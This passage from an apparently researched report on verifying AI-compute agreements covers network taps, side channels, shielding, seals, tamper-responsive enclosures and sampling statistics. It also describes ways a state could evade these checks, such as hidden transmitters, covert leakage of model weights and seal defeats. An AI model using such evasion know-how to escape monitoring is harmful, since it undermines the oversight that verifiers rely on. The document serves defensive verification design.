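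The remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. The prover would record details such as the software versions and which requests the chips processed together, and the verifier would accept only identical output. The paper cites work by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as evidence that a large commercial model can run this way with little loss of speed.

The proposal also does not limit hidden messages going in, because customers can type anything. A prover could therefore disguise secret instructions to its machines as ordinary requests. The design is meant to stop the results from getting out, and it relies on other checks to detect the secret computation itself.

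Engineers have built most of the components separately. Stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades, and researchers have built a header-rewriting device that runs at 100 Gbit/s. The team's own software simulation ran at only 39 Mbit/s. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is running a related pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

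### A rack, a pod or a building

A small boundary leaves fewer chips able to work together unobserved, but requires more taps and more inspection. The best size depends on what the chips are supposed to be doing:

| Boundary | Running models for customers (inference) | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | Possible, since one modern rack can hold a frontier model, but operators often split the work between racks | Heavy traffic crosses the boundary, unless the whole job fits in the rack |
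| Pod | The natural unit, with little traffic to tap | Very heavy traffic between pods, which the verifier can only sample |
| Building | Fewest taps, but chips inside can cooperate unobserved | An entire training run can stay inside, out of the taps' reach |

A pod running inference needs little bandwidth to the outside. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs answering customers at full speed sends out less than 1 Gbit/s. But many operators use one group of chips to process requests and another to generate answers, with a fast link between them. The boundary then has to enclose both groups, or the operator has to fit both into one pod.

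Training is harder because the chips work on copies of the same model. After each step they exchange gradients, the corrections each copy has computed, and a large run does this across tens or hundreds of pods. In Cankaya's example, the links that carry gradients out of a single 256-GPU pod have a capacity of about 205 terabits per second, which is too much to store. He proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to a processor that records a sample. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2% of the pod's price. The prover can't tell which link the verifier is sampling, and one captured set of gradients is distinctive enough to check against the declared training run.

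The difference in traffic between training and inference is also evidence in itself. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran both on two servers with two GPUs each. Training sent about a gigabyte or more per second between the servers, while answering text requests averaged around 10 kilobytes per second. They then tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for 500 steps before synchronizing with the other. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the occasional bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference traffic.

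Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of about one megabyte per second for their set-up. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, and loading a model exceeded the limit, so a real agreement would need exceptions. Their set-up also had only four GPUs, which makes it a poor model of a data centre. They warn that better training methods might keep traffic below the limit, and that reinforcement learning may already do so because it consists largely of inference. Their monitor ran on the prover's own machines, where the prover could easily falsify its readings. A tap at the pod's boundary could take the same measurements without relying on those machines.

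A limit between pods does not restrict training inside a single pod. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 AI chips, enough for a frontier training run. Cankaya expects that a single one of Nvidia's planned 576-GPU racks could train a model that counted as frontier in early 2026. As racks grow, a tap outside the rack reveals less about the work inside.

Far fewer cables need tapping at the edge of the building than inside it. Tapping the storage and compute links of a 256-GPU pod takes about 320 splitters, so a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would need about 250,000. At the edge of the building, about 150 fast links would be enough even for Cankaya's inflated traffic estimate. If quick results are needed, an agreement could start with taps at the edge and add taps on the storage links over the following months.

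### Unintended channels

Cables are not the only way for data to leave a pod. MIRI's survey of May 2026, which Cankaya wrote, groups the other routes into a few classes:

- radio and light through the air;
- sound through air, metal, floors or cooling water;
- electrical signals in power cables, metal pipes or the cooling water itself;
- optical fibre hidden inside other objects, and extra signals in declared fibre;
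- people who carry storage devices in or out.

In April, Cankaya considered the physical channels a negligible risk as long as the site had some basic defences. He was looking mainly at signals that ordinary computers give off by accident. The May survey assumes that a state might hide purpose-built transmitters in its servers and recommends much stronger protection.

Stopping every bit would be extremely expensive, so the survey aims to hold leaks to a few kilobits per second. It relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data through a noisy channel:

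C = B log₂(1 + SNR).

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the available frequency band) in hertz, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio (signal power divided by noise power). The formula holds for any transmitter and any code, so a defender can use it without knowing what equipment the prover has hidden.

Suppose a hidden transmitter could use 1 gigahertz (GHz) of radio bandwidth, and the verifier wants to hold it to 1 kilobit per second (kbit/s). Then

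1,000 = 1,000,000,000 × log₂(1 + SNR)

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷.

The signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 dB below it. If signal and noise started out equally strong, the verifier could get 40 dB from shielding and 22 dB from extra noise, since decibels add. The noise has to cover the whole band, because a gap only 1 kilohertz wide, where the signal was as strong as the noise, would carry 1 kbit/s by itself.

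At such rates a large model is very slow to move. One with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 560 billion bits. At 5 kbit/s, moving it takes

560,000,000,000 / 5,000 = 112,000,000 seconds,

or about three and a half years. Text is much smaller. At 16 bits per token, 5 kbit/s is enough for about 300 tokens a second, so a prover could still get short answers out of a secret computation.

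The limit also has to apply to the building as a whole. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 350 pods like the one in the example. If each leaked 5 kbit/s to its own receiver outside, together they could leak the same model in less than four days. If the prover could exploit the worst-case 40 Mbit/s in the tapped link, leaking the model would take four hours. Expensive shielding would achieve little until the verifier can repeat the computations exactly.

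### Shielding, filters, noise and sensors

Shielding weakens a signal before it gets out. In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds the eight racks, with more metal sheets between them. A millimetre of steel stops nearly all radio at the frequencies that computer memory uses, so the weak points are the doors and the openings for air, water and cables. Each opening leads through a duct with at least two right-angled bends, which weaken sound as well as radio. Gaps between the racks and soft mounts underneath keep vibrations from spreading.

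An unbroken column of cooling water can carry sound and electrical signals, so the design lets the water fall through air into a transparent tank. The tank also lets inspectors see that nobody has run a cable through the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from below.

Filters on the power cables block high frequencies but have to let the mains current through. Commercial filters typically leave a band several kilohertz wide unfiltered. With 10 kilohertz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, one cable could carry 10 kbit/s, and the pod's 64 cables could together carry 640 kbit/s. Filters alone therefore don't meet the target, so the verifier also has to add noise to the cables.

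A transmitter inside the enclosure fills the radio band with random noise, and the metal keeps that noise from disturbing anyone outside. The noise could keep the verifier's own sensors from detecting a signal. To avoid this, the verifier can switch the noise off for brief, unpredictable moments and listen, or subtract it from the sensor readings, since the verifier knows exactly what noise it is making. Researchers using ordinary radio equipment have reduced their own noise by 39 dB by subtraction. A prover then has to keep its signal weak enough to escape the sensors, which makes it easier for the noise to drown the signal out.

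To defend against hidden signals in a declared fibre, the verifier can convert the light into an electrical signal at the boundary and resend it with its own laser, so that none of the prover's light leaves the pod. For inference, this takes a handful of devices that cost hundreds of dollars each.

MIRI also suggests not telling the prover how sensitive the sensors are, so that the prover can never be sure a signal is weak enough to go undetected. This conflicts with the overview's rule that both sides test the sensors to confirm they work as specified. A prover worried about spying has good reason to refuse a sensor with secret capabilities. A compromise might be for both sides to test everything about the sensor except its alarm threshold, which the verifier would set in secret.

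The survey estimates that parts for an eight-rack pod would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks, and concludes that the defences would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. These estimates come from three weeks of research, without a prototype. The power filters are probably the largest and least certain expense, because manufacturers now assemble them largely by hand, to order. The survey recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it before any state relies on the design.

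The estimate also excludes the cost of guards and inspectors, and of the hardware they destroy. The parts for a data centre with 350 such pods would cost between $12 million and $53 million. Taking apart ten racks to search for hidden transmitters could cost $40 million each time.

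## Seals and tamper-detecting enclosures

Once inspectors have checked a network tap and traced its cables, they know its condition on that day. A seal lets them rely on that check later without repeating it. The seal only has to leave a trace if someone opens what it closes and, unlike a lock, does little to keep anyone out. A thin wire that cannot be rejoined may therefore work better than a steel bolt that someone can remove and put back.

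### Applying and reading a seal

A seal becomes evidence only when an inspector compares it with an earlier record. For the housing of a tap, the work might go as follows:

1. The inspectors check the hinges, screws and back panel for other ways in, because a seal protects only the joint it crosses.
2. They take a seal from a store that only the verifier can enter, and thread its wire or fibre through the lid and the body of the housing.
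3. They close the seal, pull on it, and write down its number, the device, the time and who was present.
4. They photograph it in place, including whatever random feature distinguishes it from other seals of the same type.
5. On the next visit, they compare the seal with the photographs and look for damage to the seal, the wire and the housing.
6. If they remove the seal, they take every piece away, so that nobody can reuse the parts.

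An inspector who skips step 5 and reads only the seal's number would accept a forged seal with the same number, just as an auditor who reads only serial numbers would accept a dummy server with the right sticker. The inspector also has to compare the seal's random feature and know what a tampered seal looks like.

Seals work best on things that people rarely open. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs in racks of 72 has about 2,800 racks. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 cluster, about 33 chips a day would develop faults, and each repair would break the seal on a rack. A representative of the verifier would have to watch every repair and reseal the rack. Tap housings, closed cable ducts and spare-parts cabinets are better places for seals because they can stay shut for months.

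### The seals that nuclear inspectors use

The IAEA keeps tens of thousands of seals on containers of nuclear material, on its cameras and on other equipment. It has relied mainly on three types:

| Seal | What makes each one unique | How inspectors read it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap closed over a wire | Random marks inside the cap, which the agency photographs before issuing it | They remove it and send it to a laboratory, which compares the marks | Whether someone opened or replaced it |
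| Bundle of optical fibres | Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, which leaves a pattern of bright and dark points | They photograph the pattern on the spot | The same, without removing the seal |
| Electronic seal with a fibre loop | A secret key inside the seal | They download its log, or receive it over a secure link | The time of every opening and closing |

The metal cap is cheap and needs no power, but inspectors can't tell whether someone has tampered with it until the laboratory has examined it. The agency has begun replacing it with a passive seal that inspectors can check on site.

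The times in an electronic seal's log would be especially useful in a data centre. If the log shows that someone opened a tap's housing at 03:12 for four minutes, the verifier can check the door records and video for those minutes. But an electronic seal contains a processor, so it raises the same questions of trust as the tap it protects.

### Marks made of random particles

Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories developed a mark for missiles similar to the one Bauder had proposed. The mark, called a reflective particle tag, was a patch of clear resin containing flakes of a shiny mineral that settled at random angles. A reading device lights the patch from several directions in turn, and different flakes flash each time. A forger would have to reproduce each flake's angle as well as its position, so copying one photograph would not be enough.

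Sandia developed the tag for START, but the treaty used serial numbers instead, which each mobile missile's owner applied using its own technology. The tag was much harder to forge, but the two governments decided they could manage without it, perhaps because a missile is hard to duplicate and they had other ways of counting missiles. A network tap is much easier to replace than a missile, so a serial number would be weaker evidence in a data centre.

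A particle mark can also work as a seal if the inspectors spread the resin across a joint, because opening the joint would crack the pattern. MIRI suggests mixing reflective particles into the transparent resin around the verifier's power filters and other devices, and having the auditing body record their positions. Anyone who dug into the resin to reach the electronics would have to put thousands of particles back in place to avoid detection. MIRI notes that this protects only against tampering after manufacture. The mark would not reveal changes made to the circuit before the resin set.

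### How well seals resist attack

The physicist Roger Johnston led teams that tested seals at two American national laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne. They examined 244 kinds of seal, from cheap plastic loops to electronic devices, including some that governments used for nuclear material. The teams used only simple tools, and counted a seal as defeated if they could open it without the usual inspection detecting it afterward.

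| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one practised person to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |

More expensive and more complicated seals were not reliably better. Johnston's maxim is that the more high technology a security device uses, the less careful thought has gone into it.

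These results reflect how people ordinarily used the seals as much as the seals themselves. Many were commercial cargo seals, which a tired worker at a loading dock might look at for a few seconds. Johnston argued that a seal is no better than its "use protocol", meaning everything people do with it from purchase to disposal, and that small changes to the protocol would have stopped many of the attacks. He proposed inexpensive remedies, such as teaching inspectors the most likely attacks on the seal they are checking, having them practise on tampered examples, and giving them longer to check each seal.

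The figures also apply only if nobody is watching. Opening and reclosing the seals on 1,000 taps would take a prover about 23 hours of uninterrupted work at the average speed, much of it in view of cameras. Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but rely on the difficulty of doing it many times unnoticed. That argument is weaker for taps, because a prover may need to alter only one.

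Johnston also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret number when the inspector closes it and erases the number the moment anyone opens it. On the next visit, the inspector asks for the number, and an attacker who has opened the seal can only guess. With a six-digit number, a guess has one chance in a million of being right. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair the damage or make a replacement.

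Such a seal needs a sensor, a power supply and a fast way to erase its memory. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses the same parts but surrounds the whole device instead of sealing one joint.

### Meshes, capacitance and radio

Banks and companies that issue digital certificates keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers inside a protective shell. Many of these shells contain a security mesh. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes the mesh as a pattern of sensing tracks that covers an area to detect physical intrusion. Drilling through the shell is likely to cut a track or press two together.

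The simplest circuit measures the mesh's resistance, which changes sharply when a track breaks. A more sensitive one measures capacitance, the amount of charge that two neighbouring conductors hold at a given voltage. Capacitance can change when a foreign object comes close, even if no track breaks.

Götte and Scheuermann instead send a very short electrical pulse along the track and record its echoes. Any disturbance reflects part of the pulse, and the timing of the echo depends on where the disturbance is. Their circuit uses less than €10 of components and resolves time differences of under 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), about 25 times finer than earlier work. A pulse on a circuit board travels roughly 3 cm in that time, but it has to go out and back, so the circuit can separate disturbances about 1.5 cm apart. A simple classifier missed none of the attacks they tried, which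 included touching the mesh with a measuring probe and soldering fine wires to it, but a state laboratory could try other methods.

A mesh has to cover every surface of an enclosure, which is awkward when the enclosure is large. *Suppressing Side Channels* describes a metal enclosure for an eight-rack pod with about 68 m² of panels. A mesh with one track every 0.3 mm would need about 227 km of track to cover them.

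*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that needs no tracks. It transmits a radio signal inside a metal case and records how the signal arrives at a receiver after bouncing off everything inside. A monitor compares each new measurement with a reference fingerprint of the interior and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Under ideal conditions, the system could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick pushed 16 mm into the case. In a running server, the needle had to be thicker and go in further to be detected. Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metal probes, and plastic or glass might disturb the signal less.

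One problem is that the moving metal in a running server's fans changes the fingerprint. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves, so the system can measure the same case in many ways. The new version works better with fans and makes the expected signal harder for an attacker to fake. It can also work with as little as 20 MHz of bandwidth, where the original needed several GHz, so the equipment could be cheaper.

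None of these sensors detects every kind of attack. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages, temperature and rapid changes in temperature. They also suggest spreading the sensors around the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable them all at a single point.

### Batteries and responses

Active sensors have to work while a device is being shipped or stored, so they need a battery, which adds weight and limits how long the device can stay in storage. To save power, designers often settle for coarse measurements. When the battery runs out, the device has to treat the loss of power as an attack and erase its keys, because an attacker could otherwise wait for the battery to die before tampering. A verifier that keeps spare taps for several years would therefore have to maintain their batteries or load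 new keys before use.

The right response to an alarm depends on what the enclosure protects. Erasing the data is enough to keep a signing key or a secret model from an attacker. Petrie and Aarne add that the verifier needs to learn of the event, so that nobody trusts the device again. They suggest that every chip send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any chip that stops. Most of these chips would have broken down rather than been tampered with.

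Erasing a key does not stop an AI chip from computing, so limits on its future use require an enclosure that can disable it permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways of doing this:

- Capacitors store charge during normal operation and release it into the chip as a damaging surge. Engineers could add these to existing hardware.
- Antifuses, tiny switches that a high voltage closes permanently, change the chip's circuits so that it can no longer work. The manufacturer has to design them into the chip.
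- A thin layer of reactive material on the chip's surface destroys it with heat. This is the most experimental option.

A conference talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), reports mixed results from destroying GPUs by force and acknowledges that the method would need permits, trained staff and further safety work. Few data-centre operators would want any of these mechanisms near chips that cost $30,000 each.

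### What a security certificate shows

Buyers of hardware security modules usually look for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the American standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. The standard has four levels of physical security:

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | An opaque covering, with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering |
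| 3 | A strong case or hard coating, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that detect intrusion from any side and erase the keys, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

A tamper-evident device corresponds roughly to Level 2, and tamper-responsive devices begin at Level 3. Only Level 4 covers an attacker who breaks through the enclosure wall instead of opening the door.

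Few products reach Level 4 of FIPS 140. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four, made by IBM and Private Machines and certified under various versions of the standard. HashiCorp's partner listing, *Private Machines*, describes one of them as the first cloud server to reach Level 4 under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. It also repeats the vendor's promise that outsiders cannot reach the data "even with physical access and even when compelled".

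According to Petrie and Aarne, nobody has publicly broken these products, but the makers publish little about how the protections work. This secrecy may slow an attacker, but it has also given outside experts less chance to find weaknesses, and a rival government would have to trust protections it could not examine.

The certificate means that an accredited laboratory checked the device against a list of requirements. It is not an estimate of what a state would have to spend to defeat the device. The United States and Canada run the certification programme, so a Chinese verifier would have little reason to rely on its findings. The certificate also covers only what is inside a defined boundary. In 2001 researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM coprocessor whose hardware held the highest rating under an earlier version of the standard. They exploited a flaw in the banking software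 running on it, without tampering with the enclosure.

### Enclosures that derive a key from their own structure

Some designers have tried to get rid of the battery by making the enclosure itself a PUF, so that its mesh produces the device's key. One cover made from ordinary flexible circuit board works like this:

1. When the power comes on, a circuit checks the mesh for broken or touching electrodes.
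2. It measures the capacitances between the electrodes, which differ slightly from one cover to the next.
3. It turns these measurements into a key, using error correction to remove the noise.
4. The key decrypts the software or data that the device needs.

If someone drilled through the cover while the device was off, the capacitances would change, the circuit would compute the wrong key, and the data would remain encrypted. The device therefore needs no sensors running while it is off. The designers made 115 of these covers, physically attacked some of them, and tested them under different environmental conditions. They aimed for protection comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, one level below the best battery-powered products.

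As with an SRAM PUF, overly tolerant error correction could hide a small intrusion. Petrie and Aarne also note that producing the key may take seconds, while stopping some attacks on a running chip requires a response within milliseconds. A device that runs all year therefore still needs active sensors, and the PUF mainly protects it during shipping and storage.

The key is also exposed to probing while the device reads it out, as with other PUFs. Designers can use a PUF with enough randomness for many keys, so that the device doesn't have to read out the same secret repeatedly. But the device still needs the same key each time it decrypts data encrypted with that key. A better defence is to arrange the circuits so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

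The remaining limit is that losing a key disables an AI chip only if the chip needs what the key decrypts, such as its firmware. All chips of one model could use the same firmware, so a single leaked copy might unlock every chip that an attacker had opened. Petrie and Aarne note that one rogue employee of the manufacturer would be enough to leak it. A network tap avoids this weakness because, without its signing key, it is useless to the prover even if its software still runs.

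### Getting heat out of an AI server

AI chips give off far more heat than hardware security modules. Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's B200 at 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to leave through the enclosure.

One option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. The temperature difference across such a layer is

Δ*T* = *P* × *t* / (*k* × *A*),

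where *P* is the power, *t* the thickness of the layer, *k* its thermal conductivity and *A* its area. Flexible circuit boards are mostly polyimide, a plastic with a conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. The B200's two pieces of silicon have a combined area of roughly 1,600 mm². A layer of polyimide only 0.1 mm thick would therefore add

1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C,

which would destroy the chip. A material that conducted heat a hundred times better would add less than 4 °C. The mesh from a bank's security module therefore can't simply move to an AI chip.

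The alternative is to enclose the cooler too, and let air or liquid through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the box. The enclosure's radio sensor would measure the shape of the foam as part of the fingerprint, so cutting a channel through it would raise an alarm. Liquid cooling needs smaller openings, but a rack of 72 such chips still needs about 120 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10 °C. The pipes could run through a similar barrier. Alternatively, the liquid could stay in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat through a metal plate in the wall, but this heat exchanger takes up space.

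The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for shielded racks around the systems that process the most sensitive models, and for AI chips that protect models even if someone attacks the hardware. The racks have to meet a specification for blocking radio signals rather than detecting intruders. MIRI reports that some existing shielded enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB, or a factor of ten billion, over a wide range of frequencies. It warns that AI racks would need complicated openings for air, power and fibre to match that performance. A tamper sensor also has to cover those openings.

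### Choosing between a chip, a tray and a rack

Repairs are a strong reason to prefer small enclosures, because Petrie and Aarne would rather that nobody opened an enclosure after its first closing. The failures in Meta's cluster work out at about 0.06 faults per chip per year. If other chips failed independently at that rate, the results would be:

| What the enclosure contains | AI chips inside | Faults per year | Chance of at least one fault in a year |
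|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 0.06 | 6% |
| One tray of an Nvidia rack | 4 | 0.24 | 22% |
| One Nvidia rack | 72 | 4.4 | 99% |

An operator could throw away a single enclosed chip when it failed, but not a $4 million rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after several failures. If every fault permanently disabled a chip, about 19 of the rack's 72 chips would be lost after five years. If only one fault in five did, the loss would be about four, which makes spares more plausible. Spares are also easier to use in Nvidia's racks, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others.

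An agreement could instead allow repairs under supervision. Inspectors from both sides would watch a technician open the rack and replace the part, then restart the sensors with a new reference measurement. This is close to the procedure for an ordinary seal and needs the same observers.

A single chip gives an attacker much less room to work. Reaching the circuits through a protective layer on the silicon would probably take advanced tools, such as a focused ion beam. But only the chip's manufacturer can add such a layer easily, and it leaves the circuit board and cables unprotected. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend combining the layer with a larger enclosure that makes it difficult to bring the tools close to the chip.

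False alarms matter more as the response becomes more severe. Suppose each enclosure has one false alarm in a thousand years, which would be very good for a sensor near fans, pumps and changing temperatures. With 100,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, there would still be 100 false alarms a year. If each one destroys a $30,000 chip, the cost is $3 million a year. If each one only erases the chip's keys, someone has to check the chip and load new keys. A false alarm in a rack-sized enclosure could destroy $4 million of equipment at once.

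A prover may also fear that a rival will sabotage its hardware by triggering thousands of enclosures during a crisis. To reduce this risk, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the tamper sensors and their response completely separate from the guarantee processor, which communicates with the outside world, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. A saboteur inside the building could still trigger them by drilling into the enclosures.

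### The FlexHEG enclosure

When the sensors in a FlexHEG enclosure detect tampering, the system erases the secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs claims about the AI chip's work. Permanently disabling the AI chip is optional. All parties to an agreement would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain is monitored, because an enclosure weakened at the factory would pass later inspections.

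Petrie and Aarne want the whole system to add little to the cost of a data centre. Their rough guess is that an increase of 1% to 2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulations demand it, and 20% if political leaders strongly support the scheme. For a $30,000 chip, that allows $300 to $6,000 for the enclosure, the guarantee processor and everything else.

Since states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, by Petrie and Aarne's own judgement, the proposal depends on the cost of repeating the attack. If developing a method costs *F* and applying it to each further chip costs *c*, then defeating *n* chips costs

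*F* + *n* × *c*.

A state could afford a very large fixed cost *F*. For 10,000 chips, a per-chip cost *c* of $100,000 would add $1 billion, more than three times the price of the chips. At $1,000 per chip, it would add only $10 million, and the enclosures would hardly matter. An attacker can always obtain chips without enclosures instead, so raising *c* beyond the cost of buying and hiding another chip adds little benefit. Nobody has published an estimate of *c* for an AI chip.

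A prover who wants to hide the tampering also has to restore the enclosure. For a mesh with its own PUF, this means reproducing the original measurements, which should be much harder than breaking in. A prover who is openly leaving the agreement doesn't need to restore it.

### Products and prototypes in 2026

Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures as an open problem in verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as needing more research. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for work that included secure enclosures and attempts to break them, while the draft security standard assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion.

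TamperSec, which Jonathan Happel founded to build enclosures for AI hardware, is the company working most directly on the problem. In a recruitment notice, it says that its product prevents changes as small as a nanometre to AI chips, and so stops attackers from stealing models or disabling governance features on the chip. It is seeking engineers to design sensor layers, networks of conductive tracks and shielding, and to test them under heat and electromagnetic interference. Cankaya and colleagues cite the company's website as an example of the enclosure approach. A nanometre is far smaller than the holes and needles in the published experiments, and TamperSec's claim should carry little weight until outsiders have attacked the product and reported the results.

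AMD has announced tamper protection for individual chips. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company bonds a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, to the back of the main one, where attackers can reach the circuits most directly. If someone removes or damages the sensor layer, the chip will not start. Additional detectors pick up sudden changes in voltage, including changes on two supply lines at once. AMD expects to deliver samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028, which is later than the 2027 date by which Petrie and Aarne had wanted FlexHEG devices ready for large-scale use.

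The new chips contain configurable logic that suits network taps. They are too slow to replace data-centre GPUs, as the fastest performs up to 369 trillion simple operations a second, less than a fifth of what an H100 can do. AMD already sells standard versions that fit the same socket, so a verifier could start building taps with those and switch to the protected chips later.

In general, taps are easier to enclose than B200s. They give off far less heat, and a data centre needs fewer of them. The verifier can also replace a tap after a false alarm without destroying any of the prover's equipment. The main objection would come from the prover, who would have to accept a box in its server hall that erases its contents when anyone looks inside. Letting the prover choose some units at random to take apart, as arms-control laboratories have proposed for radiation detectors, would answer part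 of that objection. The prover could examine the circuits and the enclosure, but not the keys.

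## Choosing sample sizes and responding to alarms

A verifier can't practically open every server or examine every seal on each visit, so it has to decide how many to check. It also has to decide what to do when a check fails, because most broken seals and mismatched hashes will have innocent causes.

### When the threat of detection is not enough

By Cankaya's condition, inspections deter a covert adversary only if the chance of detection (*d*) times the penalty for being caught (*C*) exceeds the expected gain (*G*). Since *d* cannot exceed 1, inspections alone cannot deter a state whose expected gain is larger than any penalty, but they can still give its rivals early warning.

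Penalties also have to be credible. Suppose the prover expects its rivals to punish it in only one case out of four, because sanctions would hurt them too. With a 90% chance of detection, the penalty would then have to be 4.4 times the gain instead of 1.1 times.

It also matters whether a caught cheater keeps what it gained. Aumann and Lindell define a weaker kind of protocol in which it does and a stronger kind in which it learns nothing, and compare the weaker kind to letting a bank robber keep the money. If detection takes the gain away, the prover profits only when nobody catches it, and the condition becomes

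*d* × *C* > (1 − *d*) × *G*.

With a 90% chance of detection, a penalty of just over a ninth of the gain is then enough.

Detection therefore works best before the cheater benefits. The IAEA decides how often to inspect based on how much time it has to detect a violation. It estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to make weapon components from plutonium metal, but 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. Monthly inspections might likewise catch a three-month training run, but they would be far too slow to stop someone from sending a finished model out through an untapped fibre, which takes seconds.

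Proof of cheating also matters because other states may have to help impose the penalty. In the basic covert-adversary model, an honest party that catches a cheat cannot prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model by giving the honest party a certificate of the cheating, which it can publish without revealing its own secrets. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that public humiliation or legal consequences are so much worse than private detection that even a small chance of being caught would deter cheating. That may be less true of a powerful state than of a company, and a broken seal does not produce such a certificate.

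### How many devices to inspect

Suppose the prover has altered a share *p* of the devices in a large hall. A device that the inspectors pick at random is unaltered with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such devices are all unaltered with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one altered device is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

MIRI uses this formula for inspections that find every flaw. If the prover has altered 1% of the devices, 300 perfect checks will find at least one of them 95% of the time:

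1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951.

Real inspectors miss things. If a check finds a flaw that is present with probability *s*, each random check succeeds with probability *p* × *s*, and the formula becomes

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

With *s* = 0.5, the same 300 checks succeed only 78% of the time, and the verifier needs about 600 to reach 95%. For 95% confidence, *n* is roughly 3 / (*ps*), so halving either the alteration rate or the inspectors' skill doubles the number of checks needed.

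A verifier can estimate *s* by secretly planting altered devices of its own. If the inspectors find 10 of 20, the best estimate is 0.5, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73. At a 1% alteration rate, the required sample would then be between about 410 and 1,100 devices. The planted devices also contain only the kinds of tampering the verifier has thought of.

These formulas treat each pick as independent, which is slightly pessimistic, since inspectors don't check the same device twice. The IAEA uses a version for a fixed number of items:

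*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)).

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* the number of defective ones and β the chance of missing them all. The agency rounds *n* up. The formula is itself an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that exact samples are at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards. For a hall with 10,000 devices and perfect checks, it gives these sample sizes:

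| Altered devices | 20% chance of detection | 50% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 221 | 670 | 2,057 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 23 | 70 | 228 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

The first three columns match the IAEA's usual low, medium and high levels of verification. A low level can be reasonable if inspectors return often. If each monthly visit has an independent 20% chance of finding a lasting alteration, the chance of finding it within a year is 93%.

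To choose a row, the verifier has to decide how much cheating would be enough to matter. The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and works out how many containers a state would have to falsify to divert that much. There is no agreed equivalent for AI chips. Cankaya lists as open questions how much covert computing would matter and whether the answer differs between training a model and running one.

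### When only a few devices matter

Random sampling works badly against a prover who needs to alter only one device. If inspectors check 300 devices out of 10,000, they have a 3% chance of picking the altered one. The penalty would then have to be more than 33 times the gain to meet the deterrence condition.

The remedy is to treat critical devices separately. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers and 150 network taps, and the inspectors have time for 300 checks. If they check every tap and 150 random servers, they are certain to include any altered tap. But if 1% of the servers are altered, checking 150 servers instead of 300 lowers the chance of finding at least one altered server from 95% to 78%.

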